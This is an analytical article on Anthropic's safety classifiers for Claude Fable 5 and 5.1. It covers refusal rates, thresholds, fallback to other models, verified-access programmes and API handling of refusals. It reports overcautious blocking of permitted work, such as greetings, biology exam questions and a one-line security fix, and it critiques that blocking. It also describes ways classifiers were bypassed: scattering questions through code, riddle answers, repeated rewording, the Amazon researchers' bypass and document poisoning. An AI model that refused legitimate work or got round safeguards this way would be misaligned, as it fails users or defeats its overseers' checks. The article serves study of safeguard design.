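Anthropic's researchers have published measurements for two generations of such classifiers. They train the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules for what to block and allow that is separate from the constitution describing Claude's character. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that classifiers for dangerous chemistry raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

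The older system used one classifier to check requests and another to check only replies. Attackers could get past the first by scattering a question through computer code, and past the second by having the model answer in riddles. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the request, and then tried to reduce the compute it needed.

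| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system saves money by using two thresholds. A probe, which is a detector that needs very little computing, reads the main model's internal activations while it writes. If the probe's score passes a low threshold, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system blocks it only if a weighted average of the two scores passes a second threshold. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at that stage uses some computing time but the user never notices it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger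 classifier, and the system refused fewer than 1 in 100 of those exchanges.

The researchers also trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or parts of words), so that a single alarming word would be less likely to trigger it. The probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though each had a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat. Scientists may therefore get more false positives from a new classifier even if the overall refusal rate stays the same.

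Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Compared with that version, the final system refused about a third less often and used far less compute. The table's figure of 3.5 is relative to the compute used by the older classifiers, not by the main model. If the older classifiers still added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the final system would add less than 1%.

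The improvement in security is less certain than it looks in the table. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. In the three newer systems combined, testers found 8 weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. This is stronger evidence that reading the request and reply together helps, though the test questions and the testers' rewards also changed.

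Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% of queries in a December 2025 test on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some accounts give this as the rate for Claude Fable 5, which came out six months later. The classifier in the test screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's classifiers cover far more and fire far more often.

### A deliberately wide margin

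Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. At Fable 5's launch, it said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and the model had become much better at practical science. For example, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialized protein models did. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help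 someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and accepted that this was broader than it would have liked.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits help with ransomware and other malware. It also blocks high-risk dual-use work, such as breaking into a system to test its defences, until it has better ways to restrict access to people it can trust. The classifiers allow many requests for low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still block a large fraction. They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging, patching and studying for a security certificate, but sometimes block it.

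The low-risk and benign requests blocked on Fable 5 make up its safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. A request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through.

A margin also helps against attackers who reword their requests until something works. The cost rule doesn't account for this because it considers each request separately. If a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. With a wide margin, a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) that makes a request look slightly safer may still leave it above the threshold, or may unlock only the mild requests inside the margin. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak reported for Fable 5 by then was of this minor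 kind.

### Blocked at "hello"

Users began complaining almost at once. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported for The Register on 10 June that the classifier kept switching Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, to Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, this happened "on the first turn of essentially every session", including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Other users had trouble editing a security architect's résumé, and an immunologist complained that the word "cancer" triggered the biology classifier.

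The greeting itself probably didn't trigger the classifier. Claude Code sends a lot of other text with every message, including its instructions and the names of any data sources the user has connected. One of Famulare's data sources had a name that began "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease". According to Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to this background text. Famulare inferred this from outside the system, but it fits Anthropic's later explanation that its checks cover everything the model reads.

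If Famulare was right, the names of his data sources raised the score of every message he sent, so the classifier was effectively stricter with him than with somebody who had connected a calendar. Giving less weight to text that is the same in every request would be a better remedy than raising the threshold for everyone. The classifier can't ignore that text entirely, because an attacker could hide instructions there.

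Some early mistakes didn't last. The day after launch, Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model, but the same question soon got a normal reply.

Anthropic estimated that its hidden restriction on help with training frontier models would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026), a figure separate from Fable 5's overall block rate. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it hid the restriction because attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be much narrower and cause very few false positives. When Anthropic made the restriction visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. A visible safeguard may therefore need a wider margin, though people can at least see when it affects them.

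### The classifier added in July

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

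Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier before restoring access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

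The new classifier is hard to justify by uplift alone. If weaker models could do the same work, letting Fable 5 do it added little danger. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, one of those weaker models, which might have given an attacker the same answer unless its own safeguards stopped it. But another bypass could have kept Fable 5 offline for longer, which would have done serious harm to Anthropic and its users. A company that includes political and commercial consequences in C_miss will choose a lower threshold than one that counts only physical harm, so programmers with nothing to do with the dispute will get more false positives.

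### How Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier

In August, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier. In its tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Most of the work went into redefining what the classifier should block:

1. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and described in detail the harmless uses that it should allow, such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology.
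2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. It produced new training data based on the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier on this data.
5. It checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful requests and on dual-use research, while letting through a wider range of harmless ones.

The old classifier could barely distinguish homework from virology, so raising its threshold would have let through more content of every kind, starting with whatever it scored as safest. Training on the new data enabled the classifier to distinguish them. This is similar to training a model on matched harmless examples, though here the main model stayed the same.

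The 85% figure does not show how accurate the new classifier is. Suppose the old classifier had caused 1,000 fallbacks, 10 of them for harmful requests. The new one would cause 150. If those still included all 10 harmful requests, the share of correct fallbacks would have risen from 1% to about 7%, and the classifier would be much better. If they included only 5, the new classifier would be missing 5 harmful requests that the old one caught. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because Anthropic says the classifier "generally" still fires but gives no miss rate.

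Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways. In August, it called the figure a reduction in biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the model's successor in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Professional researchers gained much less from the change, because Anthropic still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model.

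Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's new cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session. Part of this drop comes from a policy change, which lets users look for software vulnerabilities but still prohibits them from having the model write code to exploit them. Anthropic also calls the drop a 60% reduction in false positives, but when the old classifier blocked a request that the old policy prohibited, that was not a false positive. To measure how much the classifier itself has improved, a tester would have to run both versions on the same requests and judge them by the same policy. Anthropic adds in the system card that Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to intervene than those on Claude Opus 5.

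### Under 5% of sessions, and 36% of exam questions

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said the model's safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions on average. An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found that they blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, or 36%. The questions came from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exams, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

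| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school maths, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Both figures can be right, mainly because they describe different mixtures of subjects. All 43 blocks came from the 60 questions about biology, chemistry and medicine, so the classifiers blocked 72% of the questions in those subjects. If 5% of ordinary sessions consisted of one such question and the rest covered other subjects, the classifiers would fire in about 3.6% of sessions. Anthropic's average would then be accurate even though a biology student would find the model almost useless for homework.

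The two figures also count different things. Anthropic counted every session in which a safeguard fired, including any in which it was right to fire, while the exam test counted only mistakes on single questions. A session can contain one request or hundreds. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that a 5% rate is comfortable in a chat but means something different for an eight-hour job. If an average session has 10 requests, each with the same independent risk, a 5% rate per session implies a risk of about 0.5% per request. An agent that sends 200 requests then has a 64% chance of at least one interruption. The real risk depends much more on the subject, so an agent building a shop's website might never be blocked, while one analysing blood tests might be blocked dozens of times.

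The exam test was small and covers a single point in time. The classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but a gap of 15 to 11 could arise by chance about one time in ten. It blocked no computer security questions, but the true rate could still be up to about 18%. Textbook questions test knowledge, so they give little evidence of how the cybersecurity classifier treats practical tasks, which it is mainly meant to detect. The test is undated, but its results fit the launch classifier better than the one Anthropic introduced in August.

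The test does support Famulare's explanation of why "hello" was blocked. It also ran in Claude Code, and none of the 45 questions on maths, philosophy and econometrics was blocked. Claude Code's standard background text therefore wasn't enough to set off the classifier, so the extra data sources Famulare had connected are a likely cause.

Other testers found different refusal rates on different tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam, and nearly 100% of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% on its overall index, but from 93% to 56% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A buyer who saw only the overall score would miss the filter's effect on the science questions.

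### Who pays for a faster release

Anthropic defends the broad biology classifier by arguing that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. This argument is reasonable, though limited. Biologists could still get answers from Opus 4.8, as they could before Fable 5 existed, so the launch took little away from them. The improved classifier arrived about two months after the launch, which is consistent with the delay Anthropic described.

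But the people who benefited from the early release were mostly not the people harmed by its mistakes. The cost rule adds up the harm from errors without regard to who suffers it, so a setting can be best on average even if nearly all the false positives fall on a few professions. False positives can also cost users money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company charges for some biology requests that its classifier blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges only in categories where its false positive rates are lowest, but a user whose harmless request is blocked there still has to pay.

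The complaint is more serious when it comes from people who defend computer systems. In November 2026, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* described a product engineer who asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result. The post argues that criminals already use models without safeguards, so the restrictions mainly hold back defenders.

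Anthropic's published categories class fixing an already identified vulnerability as benign, so this was a false positive if the engineer's account is accurate. In the post, the engineer also complains that Claude wouldn't help test whether published attack code could be adapted against the engineer's services. A more accurate classifier would not resolve that disagreement, because the request is much closer to writing exploits, which Anthropic intends to block.

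The cost rule can account for the engineer's argument. A false positive that leaves a vulnerability unfixed does much more harm than a few minutes of annoyance. If that harm were a tenth of the harm from a miss, the threshold would be about 9%, and the classifier should let most ambiguous requests through. Open-weight models also reduce the harm from a miss, because attackers can get the same help from them.

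This second point doesn't apply to anything that only the strongest models can do. Anthropic accepts the distinction and says it aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models would not find. But a classifier has to estimate how hard a vulnerability is to find before anyone has found it, which probably explains many of the mistakes. The dividing line also moves whenever a better open-weight model is released, so a sensible threshold could become too strict within months.

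### Different thresholds for different users

The same request can deserve different treatment depending on who sends it. In the base-rate example, 1 request in 10,000 was harmful, and a flagged request had about a 2% chance of being harmful. If only 1 in a million requests from vetted hospital researchers were harmful, a flagged request from one of them would have about a 0.02% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the system should block requests whose chance of being harmful is above about 0.1%, so it should block the request from an anonymous user and answer the researcher.

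Verified-access programmes apply this idea. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals versions of some Opus and Sonnet models with looser cybersecurity safeguards, and in September 2026 Anthropic planned to add its stronger Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic keeps its other safeguards in place for these users. This is sensible, because evidence that a virologist needs help with dangerous biology doesn't show that they also need help writing exploits.

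Applying for access also has drawbacks. The engineer on ./techtipsy objected to waiting several business days, handing over a passport or other identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, when the application could still be rejected. Waiting is a particular problem in security work, because someone who discovers an intrusion on a Friday night can't postpone the response until an application is approved. An organization that may need access therefore has to apply before it has a specific reason to.

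The data requirement may deter those with the most sensitive work, such as a company with an unpatched flaw or a laboratory with an unpublished drug. Anthropic partly addressed this concern in September by announcing a system that lets business customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. It expected to introduce the system in phases from the autumn and to let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention in the meantime.

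Access also depends on a person's employer and country. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, though Anthropic was working with the government to expand access in the US and abroad. A large American hospital can probably prove that its research is legitimate. A student, an independent security researcher or a small clinic in Kenya will find this harder, even if their work is just as harmless, and may stay on the public threshold indefinitely.

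Verification also makes some misses more harmful. A vetted user is less likely to intend harm, but a dishonest employee or someone who steals an approved account gets a model with fewer safeguards, and may have the expertise to do harm with it. In the hospital example, the lower chance of harm justified answering the request. If a miss through an approved account did ten times as much damage as one through a public account, the threshold would fall to about 0.01%, and the system should block the researcher's request. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring approved accounts for misuse.

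## Building software that survives a refusal

Most companies that build products on someone else's model can't change the threshold of the model's classifier. They can only decide what their own software does when the classifier blocks a request, and if that software is badly designed, one false positive can cause work to be lost.

Suppose an online shop has an agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 that reads the server's logs every night, works out what went wrong and files repair tickets. One night the logs contain text that an attacker typed into the login page, and a classifier flags the agent's request as a cybersecurity risk.

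### A refusal that looks like success

The shop's program sends requests to the model through Claude's API, its interface for other software. When a web request fails, the server normally returns an error code, such as 429 for too many requests. When the classifier refuses a request, the server still returns code 200, which means success. Anthropic says the program should check the stop reason field, which will contain "refusal" instead of "end_turn", the usual value for a finished reply.

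Another field usually names the policy area, such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm" (help with developing competing AI models), and a third gives a short explanation. Both are empty when the refusal doesn't fit a named category, so a program that detects refusals by looking for a category will miss some. The wording of the explanation can also change, so the program can display it but shouldn't base decisions on it.

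The reply is empty if the classifier acts before the model has written anything. If it acts later, the reply contains an unfinished answer, which the program should discard. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) report that Fable 5, tested through the API, refused 305 questions in a set based on specialist medical exams. Of those 305 replies, 266 were empty and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. A program that displayed those 39 as finished answers could show a doctor reasoning that stops before a wrong diagnosis has been ruled out.

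This mistake is easy to make. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* includes a sample loop for agents that runs a tool whenever the model requests one and returns anything else as the final response. Elsewhere, the guide tells programmers to check for refusals, and the sample is only meant to show how tools work. But if the shop's programmer copied it unchanged, the agent would treat the blocked request as the end of the job. It would file no tickets, and the staff would assume nothing had gone wrong overnight.

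Monitoring that counts errors won't reveal the problem either. When a company submits many requests as a batch, the API marks the refused ones as "succeeded". In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", and the field with the details can be empty, so Anthropic tells programmers to check both. Checking for the result itself also helps. If the shop's agent must always save either a list of tickets or a note that it found no faults, the program can detect when neither exists. This check also catches refusals that the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text.

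### Handing the request to another model

Sending a refused request to the same model again usually fails. Okonkwo and colleagues reworded 1,115 questions about rare diseases that Fable 5 had refused, and it refused 1,011 of them (91%) again. Another Claude model will usually answer. Claude's apps switch models automatically, but developers who use the API have to turn fallback on. This explains why none of the 1,945 refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues recorded led to an answer from Opus 4.8, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's description of Fable 5.

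With fallback turned on, the shop's request goes through these steps:

1. The API chooses a second model. By default, it uses the one Anthropic recommends for the policy area. According to Anthropic, requests to Fable models currently go to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and to Opus 5 for biology and frontier-model development. A developer can instead name up to three models, which the API tries in order. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning have no recommended fallback, so the developer has to change the prompt.

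2. The second model answers within the same API call. If the program displays replies as the model writes them, known as streaming, the second model receives the unfinished text and continues from there. The program can then keep that text. Without streaming, the API leaves out the unfinished text and the second model starts afresh.

3. The API labels the answer. A field names the model that produced it, and a marker in the reply shows where one model took over from the other. If the block comes partway through a streamed reply, the stream has already begun with the first model's name. A program that reads only the beginning will record the wrong model.

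4. The program removes unfinished tool calls. Before it sends the conversation back for the next turn, it has to drop any calls to its own tools that the first model wrote before the handover, along with that model's private reasoning. It keeps the text and the marker.

5. Later turns go straight to the second model. The API remembers the switch for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail again. This isn't guaranteed, so the program has to be ready for Fable to answer or refuse a later turn. Turns that go straight to the second model have no handover marker, but the model field still shows which model answered.

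The fourth step can go wrong if the program runs tools too early. Suppose Fable writes a command to restart the payment server, and the classifier then blocks the reply. If the program runs commands as soon as they appear, the server will already be restarting. But Opus 4.8 receives Fable's text without the command, so it may restart the server again. The program should wait for the complete reply before it runs anything.

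Switching models also costs money. The API charges less for text that a model has already processed and stored, but the second model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. Anthropic gives a credit for this cost on most of its models. Its built-in fallback methods apply the credit automatically, but a developer who writes the retry by hand has to claim it. On Amazon's cloud service, the developer has five minutes to do so, and the conversation must match the refused one, according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*. If the claim fails, the request returns an error, and the program should resend it without the claim so that the user still gets an answer.

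### How fallbacks fail

If the second model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit (the number of requests a customer may send it in a given time), the API returns the original refusal. A developer therefore needs enough capacity on both models, and the number of refusals can understate how much the second model needs. Suppose a product handles 1,000 conversations an hour, each with 20 turns, and a classifier blocks 2% of them at the fifth turn. That makes 20 refusals an hour, but the second model also handles the remaining turns, so it receives 16 requests for each blocked conversation, or 320 an hour.

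Part of a system can also lack a fallback. An agent may use a tool that makes its own model call, for example to have a helper agent search through files. The main agent's fallback setting doesn't carry over to that call, so if the model refuses, nothing replaces it. If the tool then returns an empty result, the main agent may conclude that the search found nothing. The setting also doesn't carry over to code that resends requests after an error, so that code needs its own.

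When the fallback works, the user may not realize that a weaker model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of the answer text. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a similar problem when OpenAI began sending suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the logs would name the model that answered, but at first only an early test version of the command-line program displayed a notice. The shop should store the model's name with every ticket, so that someone who finds a bad diagnosis can look for others from the same model.

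Some jobs would be better without a fallback model. A hospital that has tested only one model for checking prescriptions shouldn't let an untested one take over because of a false positive. It would be safer to pause and pass the case to a pharmacist.

Flagged text that stays in the conversation can also cause another block. The program resends earlier messages at every turn, so switching back to Fable may trigger the same classifier. Anthropic advises developers to remove or reword the message that caused the refusal, or to clear the conversation. Clearing it can be dangerous for an agent, because the conversation may be its only record of what it has done. An agent that has issued refunds and then loses its history could issue them again.

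### The risk over 100 calls

If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of an agent's calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one block in a run of 100 calls is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

But the errors aren't independent. Each call repeats much of the previous one, so whatever triggered one block is probably still there for the next. Runs also differ in subject, and some subjects trigger more blocks than others. Both effects concentrate the blocks in fewer runs, so if the average rate per call stays at 0.5%, fewer than 39% of runs will have a block.

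Suppose that 5% of runs are about biology, and that the classifier wrongly blocks 10% of the calls in those runs and blocks nothing else. The average is still 0.5% per call, but only about 5% of runs are affected, and a biology run is almost certain to be interrupted. If the cause of a block stays in the conversation, a retry will probably fail too. Retrying once after each block would cut the risk of a run failing from 39% to about 0.25% only if the errors were independent.

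Blocks cluster by subject in practice. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* analyses 10,552 runs on biology tasks. Fable 5.1 refused nearly all tasks about pathogens but none about common laboratory species such as zebrafish and mice.

The risk of refusal can also rise during a run, as the agent reads more material. Outside LatchBio's biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. About 40% of these late refusals involved opening a .h5ad file, a format often used for data on gene activity in individual cells. A test that stopped after the first reply would have missed these late refusals.

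Changing the harness can also change the refusal rate. On one of LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5, however, usually refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi. Developers therefore need to measure refusals with the model and harness they plan to use.

### Text the user never wrote

Because Claude's classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, a task can stop even if the user has done nothing unusual. In the shop's case, the text that triggered the classifier came from a stranger. A user in the shop's position might waste an hour rewording instructions that hadn't caused the stop.

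Attackers can exploit safeguards to deny service. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that a safeguard's false positives can block legitimate users. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that one poisoned document can tie up safety checks shared by several agents.

The software can limit the damage by recording where each piece of text came from. After a block, it can list the files and web pages the agent had just read, set them aside for a person to examine, and continue with the rest of the job. This won't always work, because the API reports a policy area but not the passage that triggered the classifier.

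Sending many versions of the request to find the passage is a bad idea, because it would look much like an attacker searching for a way past the classifier, and Anthropic might charge for the blocked requests. One flagged sentence in stored memory could affect every later conversation, so users should be able to see and delete what the agent has stored.

### What fallbacks do to benchmark scores

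Fable 5's wide safety margin also complicated independent tests, and its successor caused the same problem. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives two scores for each test, as the company had done for Fable 5:

| Test | Score with fallback answers | Score if tasks with a fallback count as failures | Tasks with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 195 of 262 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 23 of 267 |

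SRE (site reliability engineering) is the work of keeping software services running. Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line. The SRE Bench percentages correspond to 60 solved tasks, 28 of them without a fallback. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 42% of the 67 tasks it did alone, and the combination of models solved 16% of the other 195. We can't tell how well Fable 5.1 would have done alone on those 195 tasks, because they may have been harder.

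Leaving out refused questions can also mislead. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, Fable 5 scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% on the questions it answered. Okonkwo and colleagues compare the 96.6% with other models' scores of 94.3 to 96.0% on the full set, and conclude that Fable 5 does at least as well as the others whenever it answers. But the models were scored on different questions. Comparing them on only the questions Fable 5 answered would be fairer.

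Agents' Last Exam made that kind of comparison. On the long tasks that Fable 5 completed without a fallback, it passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When the tasks in which Opus 4.8 took over were included, the pass rate was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5. The first comparison is a better measure of the model itself, and the second of what a customer gets.

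Fallback rates can be hard to compare because testers count different things. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 used a fallback on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens across its whole set of tests for Fable 5.1. These figures don't show that the rate halved, because the first is a share of questions on one test and the second is a share of tokens across a set of tests.

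A model's scores can also change while its name stays the same. After Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier to Fable 5 in July, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported a fall of about 10 points on its software engineering test. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks in diagnosing faults from a running system's data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Scores on a separate test of professional services work barely changed, which supports Mercor's view that the classifier was responsible.

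### How OpenAI and Google report blocked requests

Other companies report blocks differently, so code written for Claude may not recognize them. The descriptions below come from OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, Google's *Safety settings* and Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

| Service | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| Claude API | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal" |
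| OpenAI API, cybersecurity checks | An error with the code "cyber_policy", sometimes partway through a streamed reply |
| Gemini, through Google's Interactions API | Error 400 with a reason such as "safety" or "jailbreak" |
| Gemini, through Google Cloud | A response with no content and a reason such as "SAFETY" |

A refusal returned as an error is harder to overlook than one returned as a successful response, as Claude's are. But a program that automatically resends every failed request may repeat one that OpenAI has just classified as suspicious, and OpenAI can suspend a customer whose suspicious activity passes a threshold. The two Google services also need different code, although both run Gemini models. Google turns its adjustable filters off by default for recent models, so a developer who keeps the defaults will mostly see blocks from the protections that nobody can turn off.

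For most customers, OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error code means that OpenAI has temporarily suspended access. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, it can also mean that OpenAI blocked a single request. A program that treats the code as a problem with one request could therefore keep sending requests that will fail.

One user's behaviour can also make everyone else lose access. OpenAI lets developers attach an anonymous identifier to each of their users, and may suspend a developer's whole organization if they don't. But an identifier makes a mistaken decision more serious for that user. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can block an identifier completely after what it considers a clear violation, and currently has no way to unblock one.

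OpenAI also monitors agents that run on its Astra models, and can stop one that may have misunderstood its instructions, for instance before it deletes something. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that a conversation stopped this way in the API can't be resumed. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent may already have made changes. OpenAI recommends reviewing the agent's work, which is much easier if the developer has kept a record of it.

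### A checklist for builders

1. Save the agent's state before every risky step. Record what it has finished and what it is about to do, and keep this outside the conversation so that another model or a person can continue. Give each payment or message its own reference number, and have the software reject a number it has already used. A repeated refund then does no harm.

2. Make actions reversible where possible. An agent can save an email as a draft, move files to a bin or reserve a new flight before it cancels the old one. If a step can't be undone, have the agent finish its reading and planning first. A block caused by something it reads is then more likely to come before the step than halfway through the job.

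3. Tell the user what happened. Explain that an automated check stopped the work, what the agent had completed, and which model took over, if any. Don't suggest that the user did something wrong, since the cause may be a false positive or someone else's text. The message should also distinguish a block from a server fault and from an agent that chose to quit.

4. Log the cause. Record the stop reason or error code, the policy area, the request number, the time, the models involved and the sources the agent had just read. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks for many of the same details when a customer reports a mistaken block. The flagged text may contain private data, so it is usually better to log where it is stored than to copy it.

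5. Offer an appeal. Give users a way to reach someone who can examine the log, finish an urgent job by other means and report the mistake to the model's developer. Organizations that are blocked repeatedly may qualify for a verified-access programme, but they should check which models it covers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that its cybersecurity programme doesn't currently include Opus 5.5.

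6. Alert someone when the refusal rate changes suddenly. If a classifier normally blocks 1% of 10,000 daily conversations, chance alone will usually keep the number between about 80 and 120, so 150 deserves investigation. Count affected conversations as well as blocked requests, because one stuck agent can produce hundreds of blocks. Track refusals that no fallback answered separately. Anthropic suggests watching the gap between refusals and fallback answers, but one refusal can lead to many fallback answers in a long conversation, and the totals may then hide refusals that nobody answered.

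7. Rehearse refusals before launch. Have a test version of the API refuse at the first call, halfway through a sentence, during a tool call and when the fallback model is at its limit. After each test, check whether the agent lost any work or did anything twice, and whether the user's message explained what had happened.
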